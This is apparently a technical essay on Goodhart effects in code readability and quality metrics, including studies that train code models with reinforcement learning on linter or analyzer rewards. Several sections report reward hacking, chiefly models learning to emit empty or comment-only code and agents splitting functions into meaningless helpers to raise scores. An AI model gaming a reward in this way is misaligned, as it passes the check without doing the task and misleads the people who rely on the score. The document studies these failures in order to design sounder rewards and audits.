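Suppose that a team times readers on modules of equal size whose functions differ in average length L, and that the true reading time in seconds is

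time = 60 + L + 200/L

The last term represents the jumps between functions, which become more frequent as functions get shorter. The team has tested only modules with average lengths of 20 to 60 lines and draws a straight line between the two ends of that range.

| Average function length | True reading time | Time on the straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 60 lines | 123 s | 123 s |
| 40 lines | 105 s | 107 s |
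| 20 lines | 90 s | 90 s |
| 5 lines | 105 s | 78 s |
| 2 lines | 162 s | 75 s |

Within the tested range, the fitted line is never off by more than two seconds. It predicts that shorter functions are always faster to read, so an agent that follows it will end up with functions of one or two lines, although readers would be fastest at about 14.

In a change of regime, the relation itself differs from one region to another, so a formula can be exactly right for everything observed and still be wrong elsewhere. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low above its design speed. Similarly, one-line functions can have inflated Maintainability Index values because their line count no longer measures size. A switch from human to machine authors could be another change of regime if a score relies on habits that people have and models lack.

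A team can fix model insufficiency by testing readers on a wider range of code and fitting a better curve. After a regime change, the team has to test readers on code from the new source, because more snippets of the old kind don't help.

### When more selection lowers comprehension

As before, score and comprehension are in standard deviations from the average and correlate at 0.3. If all possible programs lie inside a circle, as in Garrabrant's example, and its radius is four standard deviations, a program with score M can have a comprehension of at most √(16 − M²). This limit shrinks to zero as M approaches 4.

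| Score of the selected version | Versions needed to find one this good | Highest possible comprehension | Expected comprehension |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 45 | 3.46 | 0.60 |
| 3.0 | 850 | 2.65 | 0.83 |
| 3.5 | 7,600 | 1.94 | 0.75 |
| 3.9 | 250,000 | 0.89 | 0.28 |
| 3.99 | 10 million | 0.28 | 0.03 |

Expected comprehension peaks at about 0.83, after roughly a thousand versions, and then falls. With ten million versions, the team gets a nearly perfect score and a program that is no easier to read than an average one. The correlation across all programs stays at about 0.3 because the extreme programs are so rare, so a test on ordinary code would not reveal the decline.

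Real programs have a boundary because a function still has to do its job, though the boundary isn't a circle and nobody knows how far out it is. If `late_fees` must add up fees on overdue items, only a few kinds of program can do that with a Cognitive Complexity of 0, and they may be strange.

### The code on which readers checked the scores

Of the common scores, Cognitive Complexity has the broadest evidence. Of the ten data sets that Muñoz Barón and colleagues pooled, five are in Java, two in C or C++, and one each in Scala, C# and JavaScript. None is in Python, which several of the experiments with agents used. In six of the sets, all the readers were students. The literature search ended in July 2019, so the snippets predate coding assistants based on large language models.

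The ten sets had median Cognitive Complexity scores from 1 to 7.5, and in nine of them no snippet scored above 16. The remaining set reached 46, but its median was 7.5, so probably few of its 50 snippets scored near 46. A function that scores 60 is outside the tested range, and one that scores 35 is effectively outside it too.

The valid range is less clear at the low end. Eight of the ten sets contained at least one snippet with a score of 0, so an optimized function with that score seems to be in range. However, a person who writes a function with no loops or conditions usually had a simple task, while an agent can bring a function to 0 by moving its logic into ten helpers or into arithmetic. The two functions may have little in common besides the score, so a team has to compare other properties of the code as well.

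Each learned model is based on fewer data sets, between one and three. Sergeyuk, Serova and colleagues describe their origins in *Reassessing Java Code Readability Models with a Human-Centered Approach* (2024).

| Score | Code used to build it | Who rated the code |
|---|---|---|
| Model by Posnett and colleagues (volume, token entropy, lines) | 100 Java snippets | Students |
| Dorn's model | 360 snippets of 10 to 50 lines in Java, Python and C++ | More than 5,000 people |
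| 2018 model by Scalabrino and colleagues | 200 methods from four Java projects, plus the two sets above | Nine students for the new methods |
| Maintainability Index | A few Hewlett-Packard systems in C and Pascal | Engineers |

People wrote all of this code, and nobody wrote it to please the model in question, because the model did not exist yet.

### The formulas at their limits

Even without data, a metric's formula shows which changes an optimizer will favor. In the Maintainability Index, the length term is −16.2 ln(lines of code). Halving the average function length adds 16.2 × ln 2 = 11.2 points, whereas cutting cyclomatic complexity by 10 adds 0.23 × 10 = 2.3. A developer would have to remove 49 decisions from a function to gain as much as by halving its length.

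Because of the logarithm, going from two lines to one adds as many points as going from 200 to 100. Cutting 200 lines to 100 could plausibly help a reader a great deal, while cutting two lines to one usually means joining two statements. Fitting the formula to ordinary functions did not require distinguishing these cases.

Here is `late_fees` in a form that does well on nearly every count:

```python
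def late_fees(orders, today):
    return sum(map(lambda i: i.price * 0.1 * (i.due < today), chain.from_iterable(map(lambda o: o.items, orders))))
```

The function `chain.from_iterable` comes from Python's standard library and joins several lists into one sequence.

| Score | Original | Two-line version |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 8 | 2 |
| Cyclomatic complexity | 4 | 1 |
| Cognitive Complexity | 6 | 0 |
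| Halstead volume | 190 | 187 |
| Maintainability Index, original scale | 109.1 | 132.3 |

The two versions compute the same total from nearly the same number of tokens, so the Halstead volume hardly changes. The lower line count accounts for 22.5 of the 23.2 points gained on the Maintainability Index. Most readers would probably find the original easier to read. The second version would break a linter's limit on line length, but an agent could wrap the long line and keep the improvement in both complexity scores.

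Comments offer another way to raise the index. The versions that count them usually add the term

50 × sin(√(2.4 × C))

where C is the share of comments. A sine rises and falls, so the term has a maximum. It reaches 50 points when √(2.4 × C) equals π/2, which gives C = 1.03. What that means depends on the unit in which a tool enters C:

| Comment share | C as a fraction | C as a percentage | Percentage converted from degrees to radians |
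|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | +7.7 | +50.0 | +10.2 |
| 10% | +23.5 | −49.1 | +30.1 |
| 60% | +46.6 | −26.8 | +50.0 |
| 100% | +50.0 | +10.7 | +44.4 |

If C is a fraction, adding comments raises the score all the way up to a share of 100%. If C is a plain percentage, the term peaks at 1.03% and falls to −50 at about 9%, so a few extra comments can lower the score by 100 points. Radon, a tool for Python, converts the percentage to radians, which puts the peak at about 59%.

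Tools and studies also differ in what they divide comments by to get the comment share. For example, Deaconu, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Do Influence Tactics Matter?*, measured generated code with the Maintainability Index, cyclomatic complexity, Pylint and a comment share computed as comments divided by source lines. With that share and Radon's unit, an eight-line function needs only five comment lines to gain nearly all of the 50 points. A function would have to shrink to about 1/22 of its length to gain as much from the length term. Five comment lines that repeat the code count as much as five that explain it.

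The other scores have limits of their own:

| Score | Code that gets the best value |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | The whole function on one line |
| Cyclomatic complexity | Functions without decisions, with the logic in arithmetic, tables or library calls |
| Cognitive Complexity | The same, or one structure per function, with many small functions |
| Halstead volume | Few tokens, often repeated, under names of any quality |
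| Maintainability Index | One-line functions, with comments at the peak share |
| Toy learned model from the first section | One short token per line and no nesting |

The toy model deducts points only for long lines and deep nesting, so code with one four-character token on each line and no nesting would get 4.4 out of 5, although it would be uncomfortable to read. A real learned model has more features, which makes it harder to guess what unreadable code would score well. The team can find some examples by letting an agent maximize the score on a few functions and reading the results.

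### Scores on AI-written code

If code from language models is a new regime, a score may stop being valid there even before anyone optimizes for it. In *What is the Difference Between Me and You?*, Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026) took 787,562 functions by human developers in Python, Java and C and gave the description and signature of each to three language models, which wrote their own versions. The table shows the average for human code, followed by the average for the three models.

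| | Python | Java | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 12.8, 6.6 | 14.1, 7.8 | 26.4, 11.4 |
| Cyclomatic complexity | 4.0, 2.5 | 3.7, 2.2 | 6.0, 3.3 |
| Halstead volume | 611, 274 | 602, 297 | 1,030, 400 |
| Maintainability Index, 100-point scale | 60.6, 68.5 | 59.8, 66.7 | 52.1, 62.2 |

The models' code has a better index in every language, but Improta and colleagues warn against treating this as a sign of quality, because shorter functions automatically get a better index. The formula supports this. In Python, the difference in average length should add about 6.3 points to the gap, the difference in volume 2.4 and the difference in complexity 0.2. The sum, 8.9, is approximate because the logarithm of an average is not the average of the logarithms, but it is close to the actual gap of 7.9.

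Improta and colleagues attribute the models' shorter functions to missing error handling, edge cases and parameter checks, which the human versions contain. This is probably right, and if so, the two indexes are for programs that do different things, and a team that rewarded the higher index would be favouring missing features.

The researchers also tested whether the scores predicted the number of warnings from static analyzers. In human-written Java, cyclomatic complexity, nesting depth and Halstead volume each correlated at about 0.49 with the number of defect warnings, and the Maintainability Index at −0.51. After they controlled for length, the correlations shrank to 0.13, 0.15, 0.05 and −0.01. For security warnings, no score had a correlation stronger than 0.21 in either direction for any author or language. No readers took part, so the study did not test comprehension. Still, as in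 the earlier studies of length, a line count predicts most of what the scores predict.

One result suggests a real change of regime. For code by DeepSeek-Coder, one of the three models, the Maintainability Index correlated positively with the number of warnings about the design of functions and classes (0.49 in Python and 0.42 in Java, after controlling for length). Improta and colleagues attribute this to the model's tendency to produce simple but unused scaffolding. Selecting code by a score that favours simplicity therefore selects more of the scaffolding.

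The relationship between predictability and defect warnings also reversed, but more weakly. In human code, functions with less predictable structure had slightly more warnings (correlations of 0.05 to 0.06). In Python code by DeepSeek-Coder and Qwen2.5-Coder, more predictable functions had more warnings (−0.18 and −0.14). This is relevant to Wang and Barr's readability model, which relies partly on surprisal, another measure of predictability. However, the effects are small, and Improta and colleagues used a much simpler language model and replaced all names with placeholders.

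How much AI-written code differs from human code also depends on how people produce it. *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (2026) compared files that were probably AI-written with matched human files on 77 metrics. It found no significant difference in line counts and mostly small differences in the other metrics. But Kadam cites a comparison in which code from agents that extend their own programs was 2.3 times as verbose as the code in 473 open-source Python projects and had twice the erosion. A team therefore can't know whether its agent's code is simpler or more complex than human code without measuring it.

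### Learned models and developers on AI-written Java

Sergeyuk and colleagues compared the assessments of learned readability models with developers' judgments. They had ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) write Java solutions to small programming puzzles and kept 120 that ran correctly and had at most 50 lines, the limit the readability models were built for. 390 Java programmers rated the snippets, about seven each. They scored each snippet on twelve aspects, such as naming, nesting and whether the goal was clear, and then decided whether it was readable. A snippet counted as readable if most of its raters said so.

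The measure of agreement was the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 when two sets of yes-or-no labels match perfectly and about 0 when they match no better than chance.

| Model | Snippets it labelled readable, out of 120 | Agreement with developers |
|---|---|---|
| Scalabrino and colleagues (2018) | 73 | 0.325 |
| Mi and colleagues (deep learning) | 82 | 0.033 |
| Posnett and colleagues | 118 | −0.036 |
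| Dorn | 77 | −0.038 |

Three of the four models did no better than chance, though their reported accuracies were about 80% to 85% on the human-written snippets researchers had used to build them. The failure would not have shown up in accuracy, because the developers called 93 of the 109 clear-cut snippets readable. A model that always answers "readable" would be right on 85% of them.

The developers' agreement with each other was also low, only 0.14 on a scale where 1 is perfect. This disagreement alone doesn't explain the weak results, because each snippet had about 23 raters and averaging removes much of the noise. By the standard formula for the reliability of an average, the combined judgement of 23 such raters has a reliability of roughly 0.8, so a good model could do much better than 0.03.

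The study doesn't prove that AI authorship caused the failure, because the snippets were also puzzle solutions and the raters were mostly professionals instead of students. Only 16 snippets counted as unreadable, so a few changed labels could shift the coefficients noticeably. GPT-3.5 is also several generations old. Still, the result shows that a readability model's published accuracy may not carry over to code from a different source, even when the snippets have the right language and length.

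No reader in these studies worked with heavily optimized code. The experiments with readers used ordinary code, ordinary output from a language model, or code with a few edits. Researchers who optimized a score heavily, such as Chapados and colleagues and Hagatulah and colleagues, measured tests, warnings and other scores rather than effects on readers. The claim that readability scores fail at the extremes is based on the scores' formulas, examples, and indirect evidence such as the reversed correlations. The claim is reasonable, but nobody in this literature has measured the point at which readers stop benefiting.

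### Comparing optimized code with the tested range

To check its own code, a team needs the snippets from its test with readers and a sample of the functions that the optimization produced. It computes the score for both groups, along with a few properties that describe what the code looks like. The middle 90% of the tested snippets is a better range than the minimum and maximum, because a single unusual snippet can stretch the extremes. Here are invented figures for 200 tested snippets and 500 functions from an agent:

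| Property | Middle 90% of tested snippets | Agent's functions outside this range |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive Complexity | 0 to 14 | 0% |
| Lines of code | 6 to 48 | 41% |
| Tokens per line | 3 to 11 | 9% |
| Comment lines per 100 source lines | 0 to 35 | 2% |
| Calls to other functions in the project | 0 to 4 | 38% |

All the agent's functions are in range for Cognitive Complexity, but many are out of range for line count and number of calls, evidently because the agent has split its code into small functions that depend on one another. By definition, about 10% of the tested snippets lie outside each range, so the 9% for tokens per line is unremarkable. The 41% for line count and 38% for number of calls are much higher, and the team doesn't know what the score means for those functions.

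The team can then extend the test to readers by adding some of the agent's short functions, with the helpers they call. If score and reading time are still related in the same way, the score's valid range grows to include these functions; otherwise, the team has found a limit of that range.

### Capping the target

Until somebody has run such a test, it is safest to stop optimizing at the edge of the tested range. *Goodhart Taxonomy* recommends choosing an option with a high proxy value, but not one so high that it falls in a very different domain from the one where the proxy was learned. There are several ways to do this with a readability score.

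The simplest way to keep selection within the valid range is a cap. If testing shows that Cognitive Complexity is valid down to 5, the team treats every version with a score of 5 or lower as equally good and chooses among them by another criterion, such as a colleague's preference. In the example with the circle, a cap at a score of 3 would hold expected comprehension at about 0.83, whereas unlimited selection brings it close to zero. Chapados and colleagues' complexity report already worked like a cap, because it listed only functions above 6 and an agent gained nothing by going lower. By contrast, Hagatulah and colleagues told their agent to continue until no design problems remained, which is closer to maximizing.

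Quantilization, which Garrabrant also mentions, means choosing at random from the best few percent of candidates instead of taking the best one. With a correlation of 0.3, a random pick from the top 5% has an expected score of 2.06 and an expected comprehension of about 0.6. These values stay the same whether the team generates a hundred versions or ten million, since the top 5% is always ordinary enough to resemble the code that people tested. The drawback is a smaller gain when the extremes are harmless. Without a boundary, the best of a thousand versions would have an expected comprehension of 0.97.

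Regularization, the third option, subtracts a penalty for unusual code from the score. For example, a team could deduct a point for every function with fewer than 6 or more than 48 lines, so that an agent gains little by splitting a short function again. The team needs to design the penalty as carefully as the score, because an agent can also avoid the penalty by aiming for six-line functions.

Properties such as length and comment share can be too high or too low, so a cap on them should have both a lower and an upper limit. The cap also needs a review whenever the source of the code changes, for instance when the team adopts a new model, because the range was tested on code from the old source. A cap removes the incentive to lower a function's score from 5 to 0, but it doesn't prevent the causal Goodhart effect, since an agent can still bring the score from 18 to 5, well within the tested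 range, by splitting the function badly.

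## Training a code model on a quality score

A complexity report in an agent's prompt influences only one task, because it doesn't change the model. Reinforcement learning, by contrast, adjusts the model's weights so that its programs earn more reward. If the reward is a quality score, it shapes all the code the model writes later, including code that nobody scores.

### How a score becomes a reward

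Several recent experiments use a method called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model writes a group of programs for the same task, and a tool computes a reward for each one. Training then compares each reward with the rest of the group:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

The next update makes the tokens of programs with a positive advantage more likely and those of programs with a negative advantage less likely. The updated model writes the next group, and the cycle repeats.

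Suppose four versions of `late_fees` earn rewards of 0.9, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.5. Their advantages are 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Rewards of 0.71, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.69 give the same advantages, because the formula divides by the standard deviation. A developer would probably ignore the difference between 0.71 and 0.69, but training gives it as much weight as the difference between 0.9 and 0.5.

Small effects also accumulate over many updates. Suppose that 1% of a model's programs show a habit that raises the score, and that each update raises the odds of the habit by 10%. After 50 updates, about 54% of the programs show it, and after 100 updates more than 99% do. A team that only picks the best of ten samples from the original model would find such a program in about 10% of its tasks. In a real run, the increase per update would vary.

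Feedback in a prompt can also include advice, such as the warning against meaningless helpers that Chapados and colleagues gave their agents. A reward is only a number, so training favours meaningless helpers if they raise it.

### A quality reward for three small models

Robeyns and Aitchison (2025), in *Improving LLM-Generated Code Quality with GRPO*, built an analyzer for Python that combines Pylint, a complexity checker, a type checker and other tools with rules of their own. It reports missing descriptions and type annotations, unused code, high cyclomatic complexity, functions with too many arguments, and security and performance problems. Each finding has a severity, and the quality score is

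quality = 1 / (1 + W)

where W adds 0.5 for each finding at the "info" level, 1 for a low, 2.5 for a medium, 5 for a high and 10 for a critical one. The total reward also includes correctness, which is the share of tests passed, and format, which is high if the answer contains one well-formed block of code:

reward = 0.2 × format + 0.3 × correctness + 0.5 × quality

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro generated the 200 training problems, each of which came with deliberately poor starting code. One asks for the sum of some task priorities, and its starting code needlessly hashes every category name and writes to a log file. Three open models with one to three billion parameters were each trained twice on these problems, once with the quality term and once without it as a control. The table shows results on separate validation problems.

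| Model | Quality, control | Quality, trained on quality | Correctness, control | Correctness, trained on quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.766 | 0.878 | 0.567 | 0.690 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.859 | 0.894 | 0.601 | 0.609 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 0.791 | 0.864 | 0.305 | 0.217 |

Quality scores rose for all three models. This was expected because the same analyzer supplied the reward. If every program had either no findings or one low-severity finding, the share of Qwen's programs with a finding would have fallen from 47% to 24%.

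Correctness is more informative because the quality rules don't measure it directly. It improved for Qwen, hardly changed for Llama, and fell by more than a quarter for OLMo, so the paper's conclusion that quality improved without any loss of correctness does not hold for OLMo. The paper also lists a gain in OLMo's total reward, from 0.410 to 0.631, but the two totals are not comparable. The control's correctness and quality alone would contribute 0.487 under the formula, so its total of 0.410 evidently leaves out the quality term.

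Robeyns and Aitchison checked their result with people. Expert annotators saw pairs of solutions to validation problems, one from Qwen trained with the quality reward and one from the control, in random order and without labels. They picked the one they thought was of higher quality, choosing the quality-trained model's code in 78.6% of 159 comparisons (95% interval 71.6% to 84.3%). This is better evidence than most studies of quality rewards offer, because the annotators' choices did not come from the analyzer.

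The annotators judged only Qwen's code, and Qwen was the model whose correctness improved most, so some may have preferred code because it worked. The paper also warns that the snippets may not be functionally identical. In one printed pair, both functions multiply a list of numbers and report an overflow above one million. For the list 1,000,000, 2, 0, the control's function returns 0 and the quality-trained model's function returns "Overflow". The second function has type annotations and comments, but it also imports an unused module, and its return type is annotated as an integer although it can return text.

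The annotators also stated a preference, and nobody tested their comprehension by timing them or asking what the code did. Visible signs of care such as annotations may raise a judgement without making the code faster to read, as with the students who rated rewritten programs in Saha and colleagues' experiment.

### Code that does nothing can earn more than correct code

Computing the reward for a few programs reveals a weakness in the formula. An answer whose code block contains only a one-line description of the module is well formed and gives the analyzer nothing to report, but it passes no tests.

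| Program | Correctness | W | Quality | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing, no findings | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| Correct, one medium finding | 1 | 2.5 | 0.29 | 0.64 |
| Correct, one low and one info finding | 1 | 1.5 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| Correct, one low finding | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Correct, no findings | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A correct function with a single medium finding earns a lower reward than no function. This happens partly because quality has a weight of 0.5 and partly because 1/(1 + W) drops steeply at the first finding and then flattens out. The first medium finding lowers the quality score by 0.71 and the second by only 0.12. Fixing one of ten medium findings raises the score by 0.004.

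The trained models did not take this route. They still passed tests, and Qwen passed more of them than before. One likely reason is that doing nothing paid less than what they already wrote. A model that gives up on the tests loses 0.3 × correctness and gains at most 0.5 × (1 − quality). With the control models' averages, the trade looks like this:

| Model | Lost by failing every test | Gained by having no findings | Net |
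|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.170 | 0.117 | −0.053 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.180 | 0.071 | −0.110 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 0.092 | 0.105 | +0.013 |

Doing nothing would have lowered the average reward for Qwen and Llama but raised it slightly for OLMo, the model that lost correctness. Three models are too few to establish a rule, and the control's averages only approximate what each model wrote early in its quality training. But these results suggest that a quality reward is riskier for a model that often fails the task, because it has little correctness to lose by doing nothing.

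Also, training can only reinforce what a model already writes sometimes. An instruction-tuned model rarely answers a programming question with an empty block, so few groups would contain one. Many groups probably contained a correct program with at most one minor finding, which earns more than 0.70. A training set of 200 problems may have been too small for a rare habit to spread, and a small penalty discouraged the model from drifting from its original version. A longer run with a weaker penalty might have ended differently.

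### Rewarding quality alone

In early experiments for *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025) rewarded a model only for code in which an automatic detector found no defects, and the model learned to produce empty code or comments. The detector gives a reward of 1 to a program without findings and 0 to any other, so an empty program earns the maximum.

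They then built a method called REAL, which combines the detector with tests:

reward = α × quality + (1 − α) × share of tests passed

Code that cannot run gets −1 instead. The maintainability detector is MyPy, a Python type checker that reports missing type annotations and operations on the wrong types. For example, it would flag a version of `shipping_cost` that declares its weight as text and then compares it with a number. MyPy doesn't measure names, nesting or length, so "maintainability" here covers only a small part of what makes code easy to read.

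The models were versions of Qwen2.5-Coder, and the 519 test problems came from a collection of programming exercises. The table shows the smallest model, with 0.5 billion parameters, and the largest, with 7 billion.

| Model and reward | Passed all tests | No findings | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B, before training | 19.7% | 21.8% | 5.0% |
| 0.5B, tests only | 25.0% | 17.3% | 7.5% |
| 0.5B, quality only | 4.4% | 99.8% | 4.4% |
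| 0.5B, both | 30.6% | 95.6% | 29.1% |
| 7B, before training | 59.0% | 15.8% | 10.8% |
| 7B, tests only | 66.7% | 15.0% | 12.1% |
| 7B, quality only | 56.5% | 94.4% | 54.1% |
| 7B, both | 66.7% | 92.3% | 62.0% |

With the quality reward alone, the small model learned to write almost perfectly clean code that almost never worked. Empty or trivial programs would explain this, although Yao and colleagues describe such output only for their earlier experiments. The large model lost only 2.5 points of correctness under the same reward. It could probably write working code with type annotations before this training, so it could earn the reward while still solving the task. This fits the GRPO study, where the weakest model lost correctness.

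Training had a much larger effect than instruction alone. When Yao and colleagues told the 7B model to write maintainable code, the share of its programs without findings rose from 15.8% to 23.1%. After training on both rewards, the share was 92.3%.

Neglecting quality in training can be as harmful as neglecting correctness. On a set of database tasks, the 7B model wrote code without detectable security flaws 88% of the time before training and 6% of the time after training on tests alone.

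The quality columns come from the detector that also supplied the reward, so they show only that training improved the score it was optimizing. The tests are a measure independent of MyPy. No readers took part, so the results don't show whether annotated code is easier to understand.

### Penalties and short code

A reward that subtracts points for each finding favours short code, because every line is another chance to lose points. The easiest way for a model to raise its reward is therefore to write less. If each line has a 2% chance of triggering a finding, a 40-line function has 0.8 findings on average, a 10-line function has 0.2, and an empty one has none.

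Skopin and Kotelnikov (2026), in *Improving Small Language Models for Code Generation with Reinforcement Learning*, tested this with two models of about a billion parameters or fewer on short Python problems. They compared rewards based on tests, penalties from a linter called Ruff, and a combination of the two. The linter penalties alone could push the models toward shorter programs with fewer linter errors that were not reliably more correct. The combined reward reduced this effect and raised the share of problems solved at the first attempt by up to 13 percentage points. Skopin and Kotelnikov recommend tracking output length, the severity of linter findings and the types of runtime error as well as the success rate. These can reveal a collapse, but they don't measure whether people find the code easier to read.

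The quality-trained models in the GRPO study also wrote shorter code on average than the controls. Robeyns and Aitchison present this as an advantage, since shorter output costs less to generate, and some of their examples support them. One control function that adds up a shopping list sets a variable it never uses, and the quality-trained version leaves it out. But shorter functions can lack input checks and error handling, as Improta and colleagues concluded from their comparison of human and AI-written code.

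GRPO itself can favour longer output. Kadam cites an analysis that found this bias, especially for incorrect answers. GRPO divides the reward or penalty for a program by its number of tokens, so each token in a wrong 400-token answer gets a tenth of the penalty that each token in a wrong 40-token answer gets. Both groups in the GRPO study trained with this method, so the bias can't explain why the quality-trained models wrote less, and the quality reward probably explains the difference.

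Placing each penalty where the problem occurs might weaken the incentive to shorten everything. Usually a program receives one reward, which applies to all its tokens. If `late_fees` imports a module that it never uses, the loop that adds up the fees is penalized too. Aghadavoodi Jolfaei, Maninger and colleagues (2026), in *Domain-Adaptable Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation with Dense Rewards*, instead applied the penalty for each Ruff finding to the tokens that caused it. They combined these penalties with rewards for valid syntax, passing tests and similarity to a reference solution's data flow. Their 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 65.3% of a set of short Python problems after training, up from 46.0%.

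They didn't report linter findings or any other measure of style after training, so their results don't show whether the code became cleaner, let alone easier to read. They also didn't test the reward with each part removed in turn, so the linter's contribution is unknown. They list length bias in the rewards as a problem for future work.

### Pylint as the only reward

Ouyang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Execution*, trained diffusion language models on the Pylint score without any tests, and the models did not collapse. These models start from a corrupted text and refine all of it over several rounds instead of writing from left to right. The aim was to improve correctness. On hard tasks, a model may fail the tests with nearly every program, so the rewards are all close to zero and there is nothing to compare in training. Pylint scores still differ between such programs. Skipping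 the tests also made each round of sampling 9.4% faster.

The table shows the percentage of problems that one of the models, DiffuCoder, solved on three benchmarks after training with different rewards. A problem counted as solved only if three separate attempts all passed.

| Reward | HumanEval | MBPP | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing tests | 53.9 | 60.8 | 14.9 |
| Pylint score | 67.1 | 61.7 | 15.5 |
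| Similarity to a reference solution | 65.7 | 60.2 | 13.8 |
| Answer contains extractable code | 65.2 | 57.7 | 14.0 |
| Code parses | 52.0 | 58.3 | 7.3 |

The Pylint reward scored highest on all three benchmarks, but a reward for simply producing extractable code did nearly as well on HumanEval. Most of the 13-point gain there may therefore have little to do with Pylint's rules. On the other two benchmarks, Pylint's lead over the test-based reward was less than one point. With a second model, the benefits were smaller and varied between benchmarks.

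Pylint's formula may have helped to prevent a collapse. It weights errors such as undefined names heavily, so the score overlaps with correctness, and it divides by the number of statements, so a shorter program doesn't automatically score higher. A model could instead raise its score by padding its code, as the contractor in the earlier example did. For an empty program, the formula divides by zero, and the reward depends on how the training code handles this.

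The benchmark tests are independent of Pylint, so this experiment shows an effect beyond its target. But the tests measure correctness, so better results after Pylint training don't show whether the programs are more readable.

### Steering without training

Researchers can also change a model's output without using a reward. Gao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Towards the Readability of LLM-Generated Codes through Multitask Representation Engineering*, steer models toward three features that they take to indicate readability: a high share of comments, good naming and low cyclomatic complexity. For each feature, they feed the model only a few dozen contrasting examples, such as well-commented and uncommented code, and record the difference in its internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing text). This difference gives a direction, which they add to the activations while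 the model writes, without changing its weights.

Three directions are hard to combine because they can interfere with one another. Pushing the model toward more comments, for example, may also change how it structures its code. Gao and colleagues therefore compute the directions together and require them to be at right angles.

Users can limit the damage by lowering the steering strength. Gao and colleagues cite earlier research which found that the intended behaviour improves in proportion to the strength, while performance on other tasks declines with its square. If a strength of 1 raises the target by 4 points and lowers correctness by 1, a strength of 2 raises the target by 8 and lowers correctness by 4, and at a strength of 4 the gain and the loss are both 16. Weak steering therefore gives much more improvement for each point of correctness lost.

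Steering also optimizes the score less strongly than training does, because it doesn't reward the model for finding new ways to raise it. The choice of features still matters, and the direction for naming is more promising than the one for comments because experiments on comments have had conflicting results.

Gao and colleagues measure the effect on readability by asking the model yes-or-no questions about whether code is readable, and by comparing how likely it is to write readable and unreadable versions of code. Both measures cover the same three features that the steering targets. For correctness, they ask the model multiple-choice questions about which snippet is right. This test is independent of the steering target, but recognising correct code is easier than writing it, and none of the measures involves a human reader.

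### Designing a reward that doesn't collapse

Before training starts, a team can write a few programs by hand, compute their rewards and check whether the rewards rank the programs sensibly. The table shows rewards for such programs under three designs: the reward from the GRPO study, REAL with equal weights, and the GRPO study's reward with the quality term counted only if the program passes all its tests. The REAL rewards are based on the assumption that a program without code counts as runnable.

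| Program | GRPO study | REAL | With a correctness condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing, no findings | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Correct, one medium finding | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| Passes nine of ten tests, no findings | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.47 |
| Correct, no findings | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Correct, no findings, logic split into `helper1` to `helper4` | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Only the correctness condition clearly ranks working code above code that does nothing. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks*, a survey of more than 50 papers by Masud, Wasi and colleagues (2026), recommends this kind of design, in which the reward comes from running the code wherever tests exist and only programs that pass earn rewards for secondary goals.

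The drawback of this condition is that a program that passes nine of ten tests earns nothing for being clean, and a model that rarely passes them all gets almost no signal about quality. Ouyang and colleagues found test-based rewards unhelpful in these conditions. Multiplying the quality term by the share of tests passed is a compromise. The program with nine passes would then earn 0.2 + 0.27 + 0.45 = 0.92, and the one that does nothing would still earn 0.20.

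A penalty for drifting from the original model, a short training run and a small learning rate each also reduce how much the model can pick up bad habits. A yes-or-no quality reward has a built-in limit, because once all the programs are clean, they all get the same reward. In REAL's training, the quality reward levelled off before the reward for passing tests did, so further improvement came mainly from the tests. This is similar to capping a readability score at the edge of its tested range.

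A mixture of rules blocks some of the easy ways to raise a score. For example, the analyzer in the GRPO study reports functions with too many arguments, so long parameter lists like those Hagatulah and colleagues' agents created would lower the reward. It also reports unused code, which discourages padding. But a mixture doesn't prevent the collapse to empty code, because an empty program breaks no rules.

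None of these measures separates the last two rows of the table. The poorly named split passes its tests and can satisfy every rule. A correctness condition protects the program's behaviour but can't stop the code from becoming harder to understand, and none of the rewards measures comprehension.

Few studies would detect such a problem. Kadam's review covered 628 studies on improving generated code, and only 70 of them measured any aspect of quality beyond the one they targeted. Training clearly beat choosing the best of several samples only on the analyzers' own issue counts, and the same was true of the analyzer loop that Kadam tested.

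A team that trains on a quality score needs the same independent measures as one that audits an agent, and it should also record program length. If the test score falls while the quality score rises, as with OLMo, the team has a reason to stop the run. The annotators' comparison is also worth repeating with pairs of snippets that pass the same tests, so that annotators can't prefer one because the other is broken. If they also have to predict the output or find a planted bug, the comparison measures comprehension instead of taste.

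## Looking for scores raised without clearer code

Splitting functions can improve a score even when no one means to mislead, and a model trained only on an analyzer's findings can end up writing empty programs. In adversarial Goodhart, the code's producer has its own goal or incentive and responds to the score. To test for this effect, a team has to examine how the score improved and what the producer could see and change.

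### Campbell's law and the cobra effect

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two situations. In one, which they call Campbell's law, the agent already has its own goal, learns which metric the team uses, and prepares its offers to suit that metric. The law is named after the social scientist Donald Campbell (not the Campbell who wrote the Cognitive Complexity rules). He argued that the more people use a quantitative indicator to make decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures".

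In the model introduced earlier, the agent selects code by its own goal multiplied by X, the part of the score that doesn't help a reader. Suppose that a supplier wants its customers' code to depend on a library that it sells. It has four functions, all equally easy to understand:

| Function | Calls the paid library | Has an inflated score | Supplier's metric (product) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes (+1) | yes (+1) | +1 |
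| B | yes (+1) | no (−1) | −1 |
| C | no (−1) | yes (+1) | −1 |
| D | no (−1) | no (−1) | +1 |

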